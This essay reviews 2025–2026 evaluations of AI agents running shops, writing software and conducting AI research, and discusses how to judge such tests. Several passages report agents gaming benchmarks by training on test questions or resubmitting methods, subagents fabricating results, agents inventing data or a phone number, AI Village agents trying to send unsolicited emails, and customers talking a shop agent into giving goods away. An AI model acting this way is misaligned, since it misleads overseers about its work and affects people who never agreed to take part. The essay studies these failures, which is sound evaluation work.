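In June 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs reported on an agent called Claudius, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, were to stock popular products from wholesalers, make a profit and avoid letting its balance fall below zero. Claudius could search the web, take notes, set prices and talk to customers on the office messaging system.

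Claudius was good at finding suppliers, including for unusual requests, but it lost money. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes for much less than they were worth. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business.

In a second phase, the shop used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, expanded to New York and London, and became profitable, according to The Decoder. Anthropic also gave Claudius customer-tracking software, among other changes, and says it kept changing the setup throughout. The cause of the improvement is unclear because better models, better tools and more locations were introduced together, and there was no comparison shop where only one of them changed.

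The profit also depended on who the customers were. Saporiti reports that journalists in the Wall Street Journal newsroom persuaded Claudius to give its snacks away. The same weakness would matter in any shop whose customers learn that they can argue with the agent running it. Anthropic acknowledges a wide gap between a capable agent and a completely robust one.

Andon Labs then opened a real shop. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, an agent called Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. In its first two weeks, Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

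Luna seems to have been harder to exploit than Claudius. In Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), a visitor tried and failed to bargain over a $75 hoodie, and Luna refused to reveal its margins. However, one visitor's failure is weak evidence compared with a newsroom's repeated attempts to exploit Claudius.

The claim that Luna runs a business needs more qualification. Luna told Sherwood News that its sales margin covers the rent and running costs, but Axios reports that the shop's backers will pay both for three years so that the agent can learn without pressure to make a profit. An agent's account of its own finances is poor evidence, and a shop that can't go bankrupt is an easier test than a business that has to make a profit. Luna also said that advisers at Andon Labs help with certain things. Unless the company publishes what they do, outsiders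 can't tell how much of the shop's success or failure is due to Luna.

By June 2026, Andon Labs was also running a café this way. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that directs other agents that handle purchasing, customer messages and deliveries. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers without human help. This is stronger evidence about hiring than about running a café, since an agent that hires well may still order too much stock.

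### Groups of agents

AI Digest has run the AI Village project since April 2025. Several agents, each with its own computer, share a group chat and work for weeks on open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity or finding subscribers for a newsletter. The project costs about $50,000 a year. Kapoor and colleagues report that the agents built word games and started a newsletter, but also made things up, got stuck in unproductive loops and struggled with basic on-screen tasks.

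Agents from late 2025 reportedly did noticeably better. People only set up the environment, so human help probably doesn't explain the improvement. But the goals varied between experiments, so newer agents may have had easier ones. The village is better evidence of how agents go wrong over several weeks than of how fast they improve.

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, attempted a project closer to the compiler. In January 2026, its engineer Wilson Lin had hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents write a web browser over one week. They produced more than a million lines of code, including an engine for drawing web pages. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that this cost between $10,000 and $50,000. The browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for the public. One user complained that it wouldn't build and gave 32 errors.

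At a million lines, the browser is ten times as long as the C compiler, but length is a poor measure of quality, since agents can easily write the same function twice. The finding about coordination is more useful. When all the agents had equal standing, only two or three did effective work, and the project had to adopt a hierarchy. Carlini's 16 agents instead got in one another's way because they all had the same bug to fix. In both projects, adding agents helped only once the work was structured so that they could divide it, which nobody could have learned from the finished browser or compiler.

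### How far to trust a case study

People who try several ambitious projects with agents are more likely to write up the one that works. Published reports do include failures, such as Claudius's losses and a trial at Epoch AI in which agents invented data and couldn't perform basic on-screen operations, but nobody knows how many failed projects went unreported.

Most reports also come from the people who ran the experiment, often employees of the company whose product was used. OpenAI's Derrick Choi had GPT-5.3 Codex work alone for 25 hours on a design tool, and it wrote 35,000 lines of code. The report describes the agent's planning at length but hardly analyses what the finished tool can and can't do, and no one tested the tool independently. The C compiler result is more credible because Lattner and Regehr could examine the compiler. Kapoor and colleagues' survey isn't fully independent,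 since one of its authors works at AI Digest and another led one of the ten projects it covers.

Human help can determine whether an agent succeeds. In one of those ten projects, researchers asked two agents to train a small neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents cheated when working alone. With human guidance, Claude Code succeeded, and the network could do calculations that were not in its training. Reporting only that Claude Code succeeded would leave out the guidance that made the difference.

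Earlier programmers' work can also help a model complete a task. An engineer at Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular tool for making websites, for about $1,100, and reported that the new version covered 94% of the original's functions. Much of the work relied on existing software and on tests that people had already written for the original.

Reviewers can overlook problems in the logs, because a long task can produce hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). That is too many for anyone to read closely, and automated searches may miss things. The invented phone number went unnoticed at first, and Kapoor and colleagues say their logs may contain other surprises.

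They make six recommendations for future tests, most of which address one of these faults or one from their own experiment.

| Fault | Recommendation | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Readers disagree about what a success means | State which ability the test measures and what would follow from success | The dispute over the C compiler |
| Help blurs who did the work | Record when, why and how people step in | The restart of OpenClaw |
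| Outsiders can't check the report, and one reading misses things | Analyse the logs and publish them | The invented phone number |
| People discover harmful actions too late | Monitor the agent automatically while it works | AI Village agents that tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails |
| Faults in the setup look like failures by the agent | Do dry runs first | The scaffold bugs that CRUX fixed |
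| A success may depend on an unusual budget | Report the cost with the result | The $975 spent on waiting |

These are sensible, and openness seems especially valuable, since outsiders learned things about the C compiler that its maker hadn't reported. Cost is simple to report, but it is hard to interpret because the ten projects ranged from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relation to their difficulty.

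None of the six recommendations directly addresses selection. Evaluators could do so by announcing each test in advance and reporting every attempt, including abandoned ones. CRUX already publishes its plans, which partly does this, but publishing them also makes the tests easier for future agents to recognise.

The recommendations can't make a run repeatable either. Published logs let outsiders check what happened, but a second attempt at the App Store task would face different reviewers and rules, and a description of the first attempt would already be online. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026) says the project plans a new experiment every one or two months. New tasks will cover more kinds of work, but only repeated tasks, like Carlini's, can show progress on the same job.

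### People outside the test

Some tests of AI agents in 2026 affected people and organisations who hadn't agreed to take part. Reading the logs afterwards can explain such effects but can't prevent them. CRUX isolated its agent on a virtual machine, checked on it daily and required human approval before the app was released. The approval was the better safeguard, because daily checks are too slow for an agent that can build and submit an app in 45 minutes. Automated monitoring would be faster, but a monitor that only raises an alarm is little use if the agent has already sent an email to a stranger. Actions that are hard to undo, such as contacting strangers or spending money, need approval beforehand.

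Consent is simplest for people the evaluators can identify beforehand. Fortune reports that the two full-time workers at Luna's shop are formally employed by Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and normal legal protection. Their income therefore doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. Visitors have less say. Axios quotes one person, Lee, who realised the agent was listening when a note on its touchscreen reacted to a reporter's presence.

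Apple's reviewers spent time on an app without knowing that it was part of an experiment. Asking them first might have spoiled the test, because they could have examined the app more closely than usual. Evaluators could instead ask the company's management for permission and leave the reviewers unaware, as shops do with mystery shoppers. But the company could then block an independent test of its own defences by refusing.

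## Open-ended AI research judged by experts

In one study of AI research from summer 2026, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were asked to improve benchmark scores and surpassed the proposals of experienced researchers within hours. In another study from that summer, agents running on the same model had an open question to answer. They spent days on each of two papers, and experts rejected both. This difference matters because many forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that agents will soon do AI research themselves.

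### Research with a score to improve

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved, so the result doesn't imply that real models could be trained 52 times faster. The comparison between models is still fair because they were all given the same test.

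*PostTrainBench* (2026) sets a broader task. An agent has ten hours on one high-end GPU to post-train a small language model, which means turning a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. The best agent scored 23.2%, while the developers' own post-trained versions scored 51.1%. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports newer results for one of the small models. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5%, and the developer's version scored 44.8%. The gap seems to have narrowed, though results for a single model aren't strictly comparable with the earlier figures.

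The newer agents had different strengths. GPT-5.6 Sol's version scored 93.5% at calling software functions, compared with 84% for the developer's version, but only 13.6% on open-ended chat, where the developer's scored 49.2%. Claude Opus 4.8's version did much better than Sol's at chat (37.2%) and much worse at function calls (47%).

Some agents in the original tests cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model instead of training one. Researchers are also building scaffolds for the benchmark and creating many similar tasks to train agents on, as *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes. Future scores may therefore partly reflect practice for this benchmark.

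In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as flattery and deception. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a method, and described it in writing before seeing how well it worked. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again.

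For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

c = (result after training − result before) / (1 − result before)

If a model behaves well in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, c is 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of c over three to five benchmarks, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero.

Chen and colleagues also hid one benchmark for each behaviour from the agents. The agents' top method improved the small model's result on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours, which is good evidence that the methods did more than raise the scores the agents could see. When agents had only one benchmark to work with, their gains didn't carry over. Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a higher score by chance.

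For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers had one try, while the agents' result is the best of about 150. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high.

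On three of the seven behaviours, every human proposal either scored zero or damaged the model's general abilities. However, agents could see which benchmark had caused a zero score and try again, while the researchers couldn't. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct comparison.

Anthropic uses the term "open-ended" for another project, in which agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, so the agents could always check whether their last idea had helped. Researchers often have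 no such rule and must first decide what would count as an answer.

### Shadow evaluations

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced shadow evaluations as a way to test research without a scoring rule. An agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors, who have already spent months on the question, grade the result as if they were reviewing it for a conference. Because the findings aren't public, the agent can't have learned them in training and can't look them up.

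The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The first, Personas, asks whether researchers can describe a language model's personality as a position in a space of traits, and control it by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The second, TabPFN, is about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as hospital records. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when new data make such a model less accurate, but not when the data change harmlessly. The alarm also had to work without access to the correct answers for the new data.

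Kirgis and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, the scaffold from their App Store experiment. For each paper, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, GPUs for experiments and access to the open web. It could get feedback from a reviewer subagent and three outside AI reviewing tools. People fixed a bug in the scaffold and asked for clearer writing. The six days include a one-day extension the researchers granted after both agents submitted drafts that fell short in their own reviews.

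The authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, objected that the agent had no principled reason for picking its five main traits, such as formal and cheerful. The agent trained the model on text full of words typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting such words. A high count might therefore show only that the model had picked up some vocabulary.

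In the TabPFN paper, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". In Nguyen's experience those signals don't work either, so the agent was probably right about the ones it tried. The agent also proposed an alarm that uses only the model's predictions. It scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but 0.60 on real ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

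Both reviewers were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. The agents also did all the engineering. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the TabPFN agent found the fault and fixed it. Before seeing any results, nine of the study's collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. The agents got past every such obstacle except the scaffold bug. The collaborators' median estimate of the chance of a weak accept or better was 30%.

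Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped their initial, more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught the error each time.

### How the agents failed

The researchers read the logs to find out why agents that were capable at engineering wrote weak papers. They identified five failures, the first being poor judgement about what publishable research requires. The agents gave up ambitious hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. For example, the Personas agent had planned to show that a trained trait would affect behaviour outside the training, but dropped the idea when an early test found no effect.

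The agents also lacked creativity in solving problems after their first ideas failed. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, and every round ended in a weak reject. When reviewers attacked the basis of a paper, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but the paper needed a better experiment or a different approach.

The agents also didn't backtrack effectively. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but it never started over, and wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it was looking for couldn't exist. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they had required a paper and given the agents no way to abstain, which may have encouraged this.

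Both agents used their resources badly. They could check their spending and the time at any moment, but they spent less than half of their $3,000. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the draft again.

Over several days, the agents also lost track of explicit instructions, a failure the researchers call instruction drift. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both final papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

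These failures overlap. An agent that stops exploring after five hours is ignoring its instructions, misjudging the time available and settling for too little evidence. Some of the study's coauthors blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into early conclusions. The logs are good evidence of what the agents did, but weaker evidence for any of these explanations.

The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the experts, though they listed serious faults alongside trivial ones. But both papers were bad, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have appeared to judge them equally well. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that AI is already better at judging research than at doing it.

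### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

To check whether the model or the scaffold was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. If the agent stopped early, the software had another copy of the model review the draft and then set the agent to work again. The agent found and used a dataset with a real change in the data, which the earlier agent had mostly failed to do. But its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution.

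Kirgis and colleagues say this run reproduced nearly all the failures, but the budget failure was the opposite of the earlier one. GPT-5.6 Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It had spent most of the money before it began testing its best idea on a larger scale, and it had only a few hundred dollars for writing. "Poor resource awareness" covers both spending too little and spending too fast, so the repeat is better evidence that other agents also write weak papers than that they fail in the same ways.

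### Comparison with blind peer review

Other developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences whose reviewers don't know who wrote them. One of three papers by Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. Intology reported that ACL, a leading conference on language research, had accepted a paper by its Zochi system, though people helped prepare the manuscript.

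Blind review prevents prejudice against AI authors, but it is a noisy measure of quality. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures are consistent if each committee accepts about 25 papers in 100. Both would accept the same 12 or 13 papers, and each would accept another 12 or 13 that the other rejected, which makes about 25 disagreements.

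A developer can take advantage of this noise by submitting many papers. If the developer announces only the one that gets in, nobody will know about the others.

In a shadow evaluation, the reviewers know the question well enough to notice claims that merely sound right, and the evaluators publish the failures. Another expert might have scored either paper differently, so the difference between a 1 and a 2 means little. But it is much less likely that two confident experts both rejected good papers by chance.

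Kirgis and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Ahmed and colleagues (2026), who apply a similar method to the natural sciences. In that work, agents tackle questions from published studies, and experts who didn't write those studies compare the results with the originals. These experts have less reason to prefer the original approach, but an agent may be able to find the published answer.

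### Objections and replies

The reviewers in the shadow evaluations were coauthors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa's review shows some sign that he preferred his own approach. In a side comment that he said he wouldn't put in a real review, he complained that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper".

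Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, since the main criticisms don't depend on who wrote the papers and the AI reviewers had raised many of them too. Evaluators could reduce any bias by giving human researchers the same question and the same six days, then having experts grade all the papers without knowing which ones people wrote. This would also show whether a person could have done better in six days, since the original authors took months. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left much of their budget unused. That suggests more resources wouldn't have saved these papers, but it doesn't suggest that a person would have written a good one in six days.

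Two papers are also a very small sample. Two failures in two attempts can't rule out a success rate as high as 84%. The researchers chose questions typical of a top conference, and agents might do better on research that needs less creativity.

The scaffold may have made the agents look worse than they were. To get around the OpenClaw bug, the researchers reset the agent's session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run, and the agent lost some context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because the two papers were similar in quality. But the run with more resets got the lower score, and two runs are too few to show that the resets were harmless. The repeat in Codex is stronger evidence against this concern, since the bug came from a conflict between OpenClaw and Anthropic's models.

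Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They disclose this and recorded their collaborators' predictions in advance. They also published the reviews and much of the raw material, but withheld the logs for the paper that was still unpublished. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan say they would like people who disagree with them to join the core team. That would be a better safeguard than disclosure, because those people could help choose the questions and interpret the logs.

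The results will also become outdated. Kirgis and colleagues planned further tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and their published runs predate GPT-6 Astra. They can keep using the method, but each test needs an unpublished paper, so they can't reuse the Personas paper now that it is public.

### The laboratories' own records

AI companies can observe how much of their research is done by AI agents, but outsiders know little about it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as depending almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

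In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the shadow evaluations, in which the agents had to define much of the task themselves. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human help at least once, and that agents did little high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but available computing power had also grown substantially, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents.

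OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher. According to Fortune (2026), it could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Shadow evaluations would be a more relevant test of that claim than PostTrainBench, although they still give the agent a research question.

Anthropic reported in the same month that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used a scale developed by Epoch AI, running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

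Anthropic derived these figures from internal records, including Slack messages. Such records are more direct evidence of automation than a benchmark score, but the percentages don't measure the quality of the work or the time it saved. Staff may also give Claude the tasks it does best. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. The evaluators could check how Anthropic classified the work.

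Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, also think that capability benchmarks may not reflect automation in practice. One measure they propose is capital's share of research spending. A large rise in companies' spending on computers relative to staff could mean that machines were replacing researchers, but it could also mean that experiments had become more expensive.

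Anthropic has tested something close to the judgement that the shadow agents lacked. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time.

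Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher went wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The test also covers one decision at a time, whereas the shadow agents' main problem was sticking for days to decisions made in the first few hours.

### How much partial automation would speed up research

Suppose agents keep getting faster at tasks with a clear score but don't improve at open questions. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the effect on research as a whole. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up is:

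S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If 90 days of work in a 100-day project are done 100 times faster, they take 0.9 days. With the other 10 days unchanged, the project takes 10.9 days and is about 9 times faster. If only 50 days of the work are done 100 times faster, the project takes 50.5 days and is about 2 times faster.

| Share of the work that speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share becomes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
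|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if many bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts of the work that suit AI would produce only a small overall gain. That is right if those parts make up half of the work, but if they make up 90%, a year of research would take less than six weeks. The argument therefore depends on that share, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development requires open-ended research.

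Anthropic's 26% is not an estimate of f, because AI probably also speeds up the work it doesn't lead, and people still spend time supervising the work it does lead. If f were 26%, the overall speed-up could never exceed 1.35 times.

The formula assumes that the slow part of the work takes as long as it did before, but that part may take longer. Anthropic says human code review became a bottleneck once its staff were producing more code. The formula also assumes that the parts happen one after another. If researchers can think about the next question while agents run experiments, the work as a whole will go faster than the formula predicts.

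It also assumes that the mix of work doesn't change, but running many experiments can sometimes replace good judgement. Chen and colleagues' agents didn't need to know which training method was best, because they could try about 150. Anthropic argues more broadly that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that great new ideas arrive years apart. On that view, f could be high even if agents never develop good research taste. But trying many options works only when a score can identify the best result, and each attempt still uses computing power.

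Developers could estimate f by recording how long their researchers spend choosing questions and deciding which results to trust. They would need records from before agents took over the other work, because automation increases the share of time spent on judgement. In the 100-day project, ten days of judgement take up 10% of the time before automation and 92% afterwards.

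## Using both kinds of test to judge closeness to general capability

An agent that can do all the engineering for a research paper but can't write a good one is close to general capability by some standards and far from it by others. People who disagree about how close AI systems are to general capability often have different standards in mind, and each standard calls for different tests.

### Three meanings of "close"

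OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hendrycks et al. and Burnell et al. use cognitive standards, comparing systems with people one ability at a time. ARC Prize's standard is whether a system can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does.

According to Burnell and colleagues, Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 for systems that both rival the human brain and can do almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.

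| Standard | A system is close when | Tests that bear on it most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | It can do most paid work better than people, with little help | Open-world evaluations and benchmarks made from real jobs |
| Cognitive | Few of its abilities fall short of people's | Targeted benchmarks with a human comparison group |
| Learning | It needs no more practice than people to pick up a new skill | Unfamiliar games and puzzles, or the same real job repeated |

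Whether a system meets the economic standard depends on how we measure work. If a system can do 60% of all paid hours, but those hours earn only 40% of all wages, it can do most work measured by hours but not by wages. The charter's definition doesn't specify which measure to use. It also doesn't exclude physical work, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills, so a system could get full marks on their exam without being able to do physical jobs such as plumbing.

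The charter also requires a high degree of autonomy. Epoch AI's polling shows that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. This is weak evidence about capability, because people may not hand over everything a system could do, but it shows that sales of AI tools can grow without the tools doing whole jobs. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

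They also say their score doesn't directly predict automation. It doesn't measure how much work remains either, because the last points, such as those for memory storage, may be much harder to get than the first. In 2025 they thought it unlikely that a model would get full marks within a year, but without a total for any model after GPT-5, their scores can't show how much of the gap has closed.

By ARC Prize's standard, GPT-6 Astra looks very close to general capability on one set of games, at least with OpenAI's own memory features switched on. But Kirgis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't get better at Epoch AI's board game over 30 attempts, although they could write down what they had learned. Those models are older than Astra, and working out a small game is different from improving at a complicated one over many plays. Improvement over many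 plays matters more for safety because, as Epoch AI points out, tests before release can't establish the limit of what a system can do if it keeps improving afterwards.

### What each kind of test is for

Burnell and colleagues say that cognitive tests and deployment tests are complementary. Cognitive tests help explain why a model fails and how to improve it, while deployment tests help people decide whether to use a system and predict its economic effects. Burnell and colleagues call it "absolutely critical" to test a system on the tasks that matter in the setting where it will be used. Kapoor and colleagues similarly present open-world evaluations as a complement to benchmarks.

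This division of labour is sensible, but the two kinds of test overlap more than it implies. The logs of the shadow evaluations contained a good deal of evidence about why the agents failed, and a developer can use a simple targeted test to decide that a model isn't yet dangerous.

People who expect very different futures also agree on some points. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI progress becomes explosive within a few years, while *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan, from the gradual side, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, from the explosive side, listed what they agreed on. They expected most existing benchmarks to saturate soon and accepted that AI systems might still regularly fail at mundane human tasks. So neither side can treat saturated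 benchmarks as proof that general capability has arrived. They disagree about how long the mundane failures will last, which depends on what causes them.

### From a failure to a missing ability

Evaluators can use both kinds of test to look for the cause of a failure:

1. Observe a failure in a real task, and save the agent's state from just before it.
2. Read the log to see what information the agent had and what it did with it.
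3. Propose a missing ability, and write down what result would refute the proposal.
4. Test that ability in isolation, with short tasks that need little else.
5. Change that one thing, and leave the model, budget and everything else alone.
6. Rerun the task with and without the change.

The fifth step is easy to get wrong. After their pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold for the shadow evaluations. The model gave too much weight to a single run and replaced rules throughout the scaffold, and none of its changes seemed to address the main problems. If the next agent had done better, nobody would have known which change caused the improvement.

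The number of reruns matters too. If an agent fails in half of all runs and the change does nothing, the probability of ten successes in a row is about 0.1%. But if the agent fails in only one run in ten, the probability is 35%, even without any improvement. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the original task first to see how often the failure occurs.

The next two illustrative cases describe real failures, but the diagnoses are only proposals, and the experiments that would test them are hypothetical.

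### The lost login details

When the agent in the App Store experiment lost track of its login details, Kapoor and colleagues blamed its memory management, but either the model or the scaffold could have been at fault. The agent may also have asked for help too soon.

| Diagnosis | One change to make | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model overlooks facts in its own notes | Put the location of the login details at the top of the notes | In isolated tests, the model reliably finds such facts in notes of the same length |
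| The scaffold didn't show the model the right notes | Have the scaffold search the notes and load the matching ones | The log shows that the right notes were in front of the model when it asked for help |
| The agent asked before it had looked | Tell it to search its files before asking | The log shows that it had already searched |

The agent's recovery favours the last diagnosis. It found a stored access key once a team member suggested reusing the login details, so the information was available to it.

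However, the suggestion both prompted the agent to search and implied that there was something to find. An agent that has forgotten it was given a key has a worse memory than one that remembers the key but doesn't look for it. Evaluators could distinguish these two cases by restoring the saved state and sending a neutral message, such as "Is there anything else you can try?" If the agent then finds the key, it probably didn't need reminding that it had one.

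Kapoor and colleagues released the logs, so the cheapest analyses need no new runs. To rerun the task, evaluators could replace Apple with a simple program that always returns "in review", and run ten days' worth of status checks one after another. Ten days of half-hourly checks cost about $120, so twenty runs would cost about $2,400. However, running the checks back to back would remove the long waits, so if the failure disappeared, evaluators would have to consider whether the passage of time had caused it.

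### The unspent budget

In the shadow evaluations, the Personas agent used just over a third of its model credit and the TabPFN agent used about 40%, although Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to use the rest. The agents checked their budgets often, according to the logs, so not knowing the balance doesn't explain the unused credit.

Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour, which would be a failure of metacognition. Agents learn from human writing, and a person with seven hours left can't revise a paper hundreds of times, though an agent can. Poor planning or a forgotten instruction could produce the same behaviour.

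| Diagnosis | One change to make | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition: the agent underestimates what it can still achieve | Show it how long its own earlier experiments and revisions took | Its estimates become accurate, but it still stops early |
| Planning: it has no useful next step | Give it a list of worthwhile experiments | It stops early without trying them |
| Instructions: it has lost track of the request to use the budget | Repeat the request every time it checks its balance | It stops just as early with the reminder |

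Some evidence from another model on another task counts against a purely local explanation, such as a badly worded prompt. Kirgis and colleagues cite a note on the PostTrainBench leaderboard that evaluators had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out.

The metacognition diagnosis should also separate recognizing a problem from acting on it. The agents identified in their own reviews that the work wasn't good enough, but they failed to act on this. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) describes a similar pattern in MIRROR, a benchmark that tested the metacognition of 16 models. Models may have signals about their own reliability and still not use them to choose what to do, which psychologists call monitoring without control.

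An agent that tends to stop early might still be able to continue. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from its propensities, or what it tends to do. If the agent does good work with the remaining money after being told only to "keep going", it already had the ability.

The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't show which diagnosis is right, because both the model and the scaffold changed. But that agent spent its whole budget and still wrote a weak paper, which casts doubt on whether the unspent money mattered. The experts who rejected the original papers had mainly criticized the choice of experiments and data, not the number of experiments. An evaluator could therefore find and fix the true cause of the early stopping and still get a bad paper, at a higher cost. This is why the last step is to rerun the whole task instead of checking only whether the agent now spends its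 budget.

### How much one weak step matters

Suppose a task has twenty steps that must all succeed, and an agent succeeds 99% of the time at nineteen of them and 50% of the time at the other. If the steps are independent, the agent will complete the task about 41% of the time (0.99¹⁹ × 0.5).

Raising the weak step's success rate from 50% to 95% raises the rate for the whole task from about 41% to 0.99¹⁹ × 0.95, or about 78%. Making the other nineteen steps perfect would raise it only to 50%. A developer who didn't know which step was weak could put a lot of work into the other steps and gain at most nine percentage points.

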